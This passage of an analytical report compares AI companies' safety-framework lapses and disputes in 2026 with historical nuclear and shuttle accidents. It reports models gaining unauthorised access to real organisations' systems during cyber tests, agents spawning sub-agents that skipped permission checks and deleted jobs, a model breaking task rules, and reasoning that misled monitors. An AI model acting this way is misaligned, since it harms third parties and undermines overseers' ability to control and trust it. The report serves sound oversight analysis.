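Anthropic acknowledged that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and took precautions as if Opus 4.6 might have crossed the threshold. Beyond that point, its policy required a level of security that the company already had in place and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic published the written case on 10 February, shortly after the launch. Misjudging the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice, whereas Slotin had no protection if he misjudged the gap.

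### Time pressure

The Opus 4.6 card also disclosed that Anthropic's staff, working "under time pressure", used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence its own tests, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered its training unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and had found no evidence of such goals in the model. The second reason is partly circular if the model had repaired the software used in any of the tests for those goals. Still, help from a model can also improve a test. When Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results automatically, Claude found grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had broken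 the rules of two tasks.

Anthropic took a smaller shortcut when it checked for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning. Because the check was expensive, Anthropic ran it on a version from before the end of training. It expected the final model to give similar results, which is plausible, since most of the relevant training was already complete. In another case, a test of whether the model could carry out sabotage drew out so little of the model's ability that Anthropic lost confidence in the results, and it had no replacement test ready.

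Some of the biology results show that a test's length can affect its conclusion. Anthropic counted the serious errors experts made on a difficult task with help from different models, but gave the groups different amounts of time.

| Model | Time allowed | Average serious errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

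The groups with more time made fewer errors. Opus 4.6 looked slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and Anthropic cited this in concluding that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. The missing day could account for the whole difference, and Anthropic conceded that the trial conditions might explain some of it.

Anthropic had also changed the pass mark for this trial. It had previously said an average below 4.5 errors would be an important warning, but after consulting experts it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now had to be more helpful before it raised concern. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both figures, so the change did not affect the decision. Anthropic argued that the new figure better reflected the practical obstacles users would face. NASA also had technical reasons each time it accepted deeper erosion of its seals, which is a reason to watch which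 way such limits move as results approach them.

Anthropic was aware of the danger. It declined to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence of safety, partly because with tests of that kind "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds". Vaughan described a similar problem in the shuttle programme.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not allowed enough time for testing. He thought he would probably have supported the release, with the same precautions, if the company had tested the model properly. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who was concerned that Claude models were doing so much of the evaluation.

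Time pressure came up again with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the model's alignment assessment to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, for review. According to All Things How, a technology site, the review noted that staff had prepared the assessment under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. Its August 2026 Risk Report also included a review by Claude. Such reviews can be useful, but they fall far short of the independent veto that Schreiber recommended in 1946.

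### Training that scored the models' reasoning

Claude models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model is cheating or hiding something. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic therefore tries to hide the reasoning from the system that scores answers during training.

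Anthropic has several times mistakenly let its scoring system take account of a model's reasoning during training. In the Opus 4.6 card, published in February, it disclosed that a technical error had done this in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training episodes, mostly late in training. Two months later it disclosed a much larger exposure in Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) puts this at about 8 per cent of episodes. The larger error had also affected Opus 4.6, so the February figure covered only the error Anthropic had found by then.

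An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had also been exposed. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid such training at all, rather than to a technical fault.

The problem came back after the April disclosure. According to Webull's summary of the August Risk Report, it affected an estimated 2.7 per cent of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic regards this as a lower bound and has introduced new controls that aim to bring the rate below 0.1 per cent. If some of the training happened before Anthropic found the earlier error, the repeat reflects less badly on the company than it first appears to.

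Redwood Research thought that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the 8 per cent error. It guessed that noticing the error would have taken a few hours, and that preventing it fairly reliably would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It called these guesses wild speculation, but arithmetic supports the one about sampling. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>.

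| Case | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, error reported in February | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | At least 93% |
| Anthropic's target | Under 0.1% | Under 10% |

Redwood Research pointed out that an inspector would also have to know what to look for. And a check of this size would usually miss an error that occurred at Anthropic's target rate. If one episode in 1,000 were affected, an inspector would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected episode.

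Redwood Research praised Anthropic for reporting the errors. It also said that Anthropic's case for safety did not rely much on written reasoning at the time, and that the incidents were not typical of the company's more central safety work. That defence was probably weaker by August. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the main claims in the August report was that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they are bad at reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thought this claim assumed that Anthropic would detect misbehaviour mainly through the written reasoning.

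These errors are better compared with Los Alamos after Daghlian's death, when the laboratory responded to a warning but did not remove the underlying weakness. They are a poor example of the normalisation of deviance, because Anthropic treated each exposure it reported in 2026 as a fault, whereas NASA's engineers saw burnt seals and officially accepted them.

### Failures that nobody noticed for months

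From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rated Claude's answers used the models without the required filters on biological requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, puts their number at about 50,000. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught, so the lack of alarms during those eleven months is not evidence of safety.

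Anthropic later checked the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the incident raised the question of whether similar gaps existed elsewhere. Like the exposed reasoning, the incident was an unnoticed error rather than a shortcut.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had deliberately removed the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a faulty configuration in a third party's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later judged that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow,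 because it found that they had never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given.

The earliest incident dated from April, and members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that it had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the members saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. In one respect the incidents are closer to Slotin's accident than anything else in Anthropic's disclosures, because the test itself released the hazard it was supposed to measure.

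### METR's reviews of the August report

After the test incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

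They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light, as it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The review's conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough harm, every gain in ability weakens the case for safety, even if the tests don't get worse.

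METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern when the evidence is about how to do AI research faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was redacted. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence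 had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

### What crossing a threshold now requires

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the company's earlier promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to build on what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

According to GovAI, the new approach requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap when a model reaches the threshold for automated research. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic has said that falling short of these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. When a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them.

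These requirements are looser than a promise to stop, so they are harder to break, but in exchange the public learns more. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes procedures for choosing outside reviewers and deciding what they may see. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of regular risk reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had volunteered alarming information. The exact wording of such policies matters more now that California has a law on the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

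Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects the company to change a threshold or find a reason to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous, even if it hasn't technically crossed one. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they are likely to find excuses when they are rushing to release a model.

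He accepts loosening some rules, because a company that could never loosen a rule would avoid making strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a model is close to breaking it. Anthropic's change to the biology pass mark would be a fair case to judge by that standard, because it came when Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, not far above the old warning level of 4.5.

### Private departures from a test

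None of these lapses involved a researcher privately bypassing an approved evaluation near a capability threshold, which would most closely match the popular story of Slotin. Anthropic disclosed the nearest case in its August report, which rud.is summarises. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs.

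Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The task was not a safety test, and nothing in the summary suggests the employee was trying to evade one.

There is no known case of someone privately bypassing a procedure, which may mean that such cases are rare. Evaluations at a large company usually involve shared software and several people, so skipping a step alone may be harder than it was at Slotin's bench. But a researcher who left out part of a test and got an unremarkable result would give colleagues no reason to investigate, and a company that found out might treat it as a private staff matter. Anthropic learned of the deleted jobs from the damage and began looking for the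 April test incident only after a rival disclosed one of its own, so a departure with less visible effects could easily have escaped notice.

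## The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without protections that its safety framework appeared to require. The company openly explained in the system card why it thought they were not needed. Critics replied that it had broken its own rules. The dispute is about who decides what an approved procedure requires. The answer had legal consequences because a California law that took effect at the start of the year obliges large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

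### A "high" rating given as a precaution

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, which covers models that remove the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. The model was the first to pass the preset levels on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

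Because of the rating, OpenAI added protections against misuse by customers, such as automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. The dispute is about protections against the model itself when OpenAI's own staff use it. News reports said these were missing at launch, but the disputed clause covers use inside the company, so OpenAI may have needed them before any customer had access.

### The clause and its two readings

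The clause appears in a table in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" among its requirements. Examples in the appendix include using a second AI system to monitor the model and limiting the model's internet access.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards for every High model used internally. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

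The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, rejected that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The best support for OpenAI is in the next column of the same table, which describes the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The risk is that a model could get round the company's controls, and OpenAI's description of it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Safeguards against that risk achieve little if a model cannot pose it. In the framework, OpenAI also tells staff to work out how harm could plausibly come about in the particular deployment before choosing safeguards.

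But the requirement itself has no such condition. The appendix also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient, and says that tests of autonomy could support it. On the natural reading, therefore, OpenAI can use a model's lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, but has to demonstrate it and cannot treat it as a reason to skip the requirement. The appendix is only illustrative and covers other dangers too, so this argument is strong but not conclusive.

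*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's commentary from April 2025, summarised the clause, without mentioning autonomy, as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. It was written long before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the summary ended with the word "probably", so the clause was not perfectly clear even then. The critics' reading still fits the text better, though OpenAI's is a reasonable account of the clause's purpose.

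### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company could not establish with much confidence. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and had relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that neither the substitutes nor the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had indicated that the model had it.

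OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The failures in Irregular's scenarios support OpenAI's position, as does the finding by Apollo Research, an outside testing group, that the model seldom acted deceptively. But Apollo also found that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that this might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. A US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the results of the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

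OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring checked a model's actions only after it had taken them, and OpenAI conceded that the monitoring did not protect against harm well enough for the formal safeguards report that the framework calls for. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had some of the required protection but not enough.

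The gap stems partly from April 2025, when OpenAI revised its framework and split up the category called Model Autonomy. Self-improvement became one of the dangers that OpenAI measures before every major release, while long-range autonomy moved to a list of subjects needing more research. OpenAI explained that its understanding of the threat was not yet mature enough, which may well have been true. Ten months later, its reading of the cybersecurity clause made an important protection depend on long-range autonomy, which it still could not measure properly.

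The Preparedness Framework doesn't name a neutral judge for such disputes. The Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board of directors can reverse the leaders' decisions, and one of its committees can review them. Unless the board intervenes, the person who wants to launch a model can therefore also decide what the rules require for it.

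### How SB 53 gave the framework legal force

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow the framework and must not make misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

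The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. It forbids companies to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and requires the largest developers to give staff a way to report them anonymously. An employee who thinks managers have misread a clause is therefore better protected than the OpenAI staff who complained about the GPT-4o tests in 2024.

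SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into the plans it requires. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the duty as adopting a plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Under such a rule, a precise promise is riskier for a company than a vague one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to satisfy the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, Gallagher describes Anthropic's document as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. It repeats the High cybersecurity threshold almost word for word as "Tier 2", but replaces the disputed clause with a general promise to use appropriate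 measures and keep risks acceptable.

A company may have good reasons to separate its legal duties from its more ambitious plans, and OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework. But if the February dispute arose again, critics would probably first have to show that the law covers the document containing the clause.

### What regulators and OpenAI did next

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

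The Midas Project made new allegations in September, this time under the May document. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times by releasing models without publishing their risk tiers, including those for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI again said that it had complied. The document gives OpenAI some discretion, because it promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. However, it also says OpenAI will publish details of its assessments when it launches a model, and the cards for these models did not mention the tiers.

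The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different gap in the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. This was a real change of position, though OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of the incidents developers would have to monitor for.

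By early October the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. The case is about the summer's incidents, not the February release, but if the state wins, a company's safety promises could count against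 it even where SB 53 does not apply.

OpenAI said in February that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It had apparently still not rewritten the clause seven months later, when it rated Astra Critical. In practice, however, OpenAI had become much stricter. In August it described a system that monitors all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself.

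These measures go well beyond the after-the-fact checks of February. OpenAI adopted them because its agents had attacked another company, not because critics had persuaded it about the wording. The July incident involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but it does make the broader reading of the clause look like the wiser policy.

OpenAI's strictest rule has the same problem of interpretation. When a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached that level. OpenAI slowed its training in August but did not rate any model Critical until 1 September, when it also announced the required safeguards. The requirement to halt has little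 effect if the company can delay the rating until its safeguards are ready.

### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

The earlier dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later, and fuller details after that. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, said this broke a promise of openness Google had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that the first version was experimental, that it had tested the model before releasing it, and that it was keeping its commitments. An experimental label is a fair reason for an incomplete report if only a few testers have access, but a much weaker one once the public can use the model.

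A year later, according to Gallagher, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company said that the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on the older model, and later added that it had done further safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

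xAI's case involved a number, which might seem harder to reinterpret. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a certain test. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher files this under ignoring the rules, but xAI's excuse was an interpretation too.

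### Telling revision from drift

In each of these cases the company could say it had followed its rules, as Vaughan found NASA's engineers largely had. A company can read a condition into a clause, call a release experimental, or move its binding promises to a vaguer document. It can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Each of these moves loosens the limit, but someone checking for violations may find none.

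Some rules ought to be loosened, though. The first frameworks were written before anyone had much experience using them, and a bad rule can waste effort or create false confidence. Under OpenAI's earlier framework, staff checked safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" and, in its 2025 revision, replaced it with a closer assessment of each safeguard. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards.

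Strict rules can also distort judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if a rule is so burdensome that people are tempted to misread the evidence, an honest revision may be safer than keeping it.

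Timing is probably the best clue to whether a company is revising a rule or drifting away from it. A change made before anyone knows which model it will help is easier to trust than one announced with a model that couldn't launch under the old rule. It also matters whether new evidence supports the change, whether someone outside the launch decision approved it, and whether the company's revisions ever make its own work harder. Publishing the reasons helps. OpenAI promises in its May document to do so within 30 days of a major change, but if the rule governs a launch, the model may already be released by then.

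The timing of OpenAI's February interpretation counts against it, because the company announced it with the first model to trigger the clause. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both the interpretation and the weakness of its autonomy tests. It also introduced stricter monitoring in August, which is evidence against a steady loosening of its safety practices.

Gallagher wants somebody other than the companies to write the standards, as an independent board does for American financial accounts. She argues that outside audits alone would achieve little, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed a rule that requires almost nothing. This is sound, but a new standards body would take time to set up. Meanwhile, a company that finds an ambiguous rule just before a launch could apply the stricter reading to that model and wait until the next model to use the looser one, after outsiders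 have had a chance to object.

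## How an AI laboratory differs from a bench laboratory

The table compares the main cases on the report's five opening questions: which rule applied, who departed from it and who knew, what earlier success showed, how well anyone could measure the safety margin, and who bore the risk.

| Case | Broke a rule? | Who did it, and who knew | Earlier success | Distance from danger | Who bore the risk |
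|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin, 1946 | None that anyone quotes | The group's leader; most colleagues did not notice | Several runs | Measurable with a counter | Slotin and seven others |
| Challenger, 1986 | Mainly reporting rules | Thiokol and NASA, openly | 24 flights, some with burnt seals | Estimates differed a thousandfold | The crew |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | Yes | Workers, with an engineer's consent | Years of milder shortcuts | Calculable, but the workers did not know it | The workers, and neighbours slightly |
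| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Very likely | Microsoft; OpenAI's directors did not know | Two years with earlier models | No agreed measure | Users |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | None known | OpenAI's leaders; staff objected | Earlier launches | Judged from a week of tests | Users and the public |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Yes | Someone at xAI | Unknown | Not near a capability threshold | The public |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | No clear breach | Anthropic, which disclosed it | Earlier models fell short of the threshold | Judged largely from a staff survey | Potentially the public |
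| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Disputed | OpenAI, which disclosed it | Five months of monitoring similar models | No robust test of autonomy | Potentially the public |
| Claude's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | A mistake, not a decision | Nobody noticed | Months without an alarm | Nobody knew the tests were online | Outside organisations |

People broke clear rules at both Tokaimura and xAI, while nobody has quoted a rule against Slotin's screwdriver or named a minimum testing time that OpenAI missed in 2024, so rule-breaking does not separate the AI cases from the older ones. The last two columns show a sharper contrast. The nuclear workers could have measured or calculated how close they were to an accident, and they were the people most likely to get hurt, whereas the AI companies had much weaker measurements and most of the risk fell on other people.

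### Tests that hide a hazard and tests that create one

If Slotin had called off his demonstration, nobody would have been in danger. Calling off an AI evaluation usually increases the danger, because the model keeps all its capabilities and the company knows less about them than if it had run the test. Any harm comes later, when people use the model, so the company may still have time to add safeguards or withdraw it. But when the company takes the shortcut, nothing happens to show that it was a mistake.

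The exception is a test that lets a model act on the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three such cases. The security company Irregular had built the exercises, each with a fictional target. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access when they did. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, and in the worst case reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

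The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet, to find out what they can do. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute knows of no harm. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do online.

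These incidents resemble Slotin's accident because the test itself created the danger, but they unfolded far more slowly. Slotin's burst lasted less than a second, while Anthropic reports that each run in its incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A person or an automatic monitor would have had plenty of time to stop the runs.

Some tests may need live access, because a sealed network can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's decision to allow live access was therefore defensible. Leaving out the limits is harder to defend, since writing them down takes almost no effort.

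### A physical limit and a chosen one

Nobody at Los Alamos could change the point at which a core went critical. The calculations of 1946 were crude, but a working neutron counter showed in real time that a core was approaching that point. An AI company chooses its capability threshold, the tests it uses as a proxy for that threshold, and the score that counts as a warning, and it can revise all three.

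Nuclear plants also work to limits that somebody chose. JCO's limit on each batch, however, rested on a known critical mass, so a specialist could calculate how much margin a second batch would use up. Nobody could make a comparable calculation when Anthropic lowered the warning level in its biology trial, so the company had to rely on experts' judgement.

Some critics doubt that AI testing counts as safety engineering. In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers had borrowed the field's terms and stripped them of their meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Their examples include "red-teaming" and "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

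They contrast AI companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should calculate the size of a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people already accept in everyday life. AI companies both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

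The objection about who decides is strong, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports it. But the nuclear record is less reassuring than the contrast suggests. Los Alamos wrote its own rules and tightened them only after people had died, and the Japanese review of JCO's building concluded that equipment failure could not cause a criticality accident there. A numerical limit is also unreliable when the estimate compared with it is wrong, as happened with NASA's figures for the shuttle.

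Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI. Engineers can count how often a targeting system fails in trials, but they have no such count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Without one, Starr's method is hard to apply to the thresholds in company frameworks, but that does not justify letting the companies set them alone.

### People at a distance from the harm

Slotin, Daghlian and the two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 had every reason to be careful because their own lives were at risk, yet all four died. Making testers share the danger would therefore be a poor safeguard. Working so close to the experiment did guarantee that accidents were noticed. Everyone in Slotin's room knew within seconds that something had gone wrong.

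When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Both learned of it only because Anthropic had searched its own records. Outsiders harmed by a test may not know a test took place, so they can't complain about how the company ran it.

Distance also protects different people in the two kinds of laboratory. Los Alamos protected its staff by moving them a quarter of a mile from the core. In a cybersecurity test, the staff are already safe, and the company has to keep the model away from everyone else. A crew at Los Alamos could check that the gates were locked, but nobody can see an open network connection without testing for it.

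### Logs, audits and reruns

The people around Slotin's bench could have seen the screwdriver, though most weren't looking. A changed setting in an AI test shows up only in the records, if the company keeps them. But people can search those records months later and often rerun the test.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in two days. The search relied on an AI agent for speed and missed a group of transcripts. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. That model's evaluators were working under time pressure, but no published source links that pressure to the failure to notice the incident.

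Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, about 2 per cent of the total. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. It does not give the size of the sample, which strongly affects the chance of finding rare incidents. The four incidents involved seven runs. If reviewers had read a random 1 per cent of runs, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been 1 − 0.99<sup>7</sup>, or about 7 per cent. Reading 10 per cent would have raised the chance to about 52 per cent. Reviewers would also have had to recognise the incident when they read the transcript.

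Reruns were even more useful. Los Alamos could repeat Daghlian's assembly to estimate his dose, but nobody could rerun Slotin's accident with one detail changed. Anthropic could restart its models from chosen points in the record and change the evidence given to them.

The results overturned two of Anthropic's early conclusions. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In reruns, Claude Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when researchers made it clearer that the network was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

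Anthropic had also been encouraged that its newest model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In most reruns the same model carried on, so the first result may have been luck. Anthropic had taken one favourable result as a sign of safety, much as Schreiber took Slotin's earlier runs, but this time researchers could check it by rerunning the test.

A model's written reasoning can mislead whoever reads it, whereas a plutonium core cannot influence the neutron counter that measures it. Anthropic found that monitors relying on this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the network as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

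### A dozen runs and a hundred thousand

AI laboratories also repeat their tests far more times than a bench laboratory could. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that average rate, somebody who ran a dozen tests would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing an incident. Over all 141,006 runs, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400.

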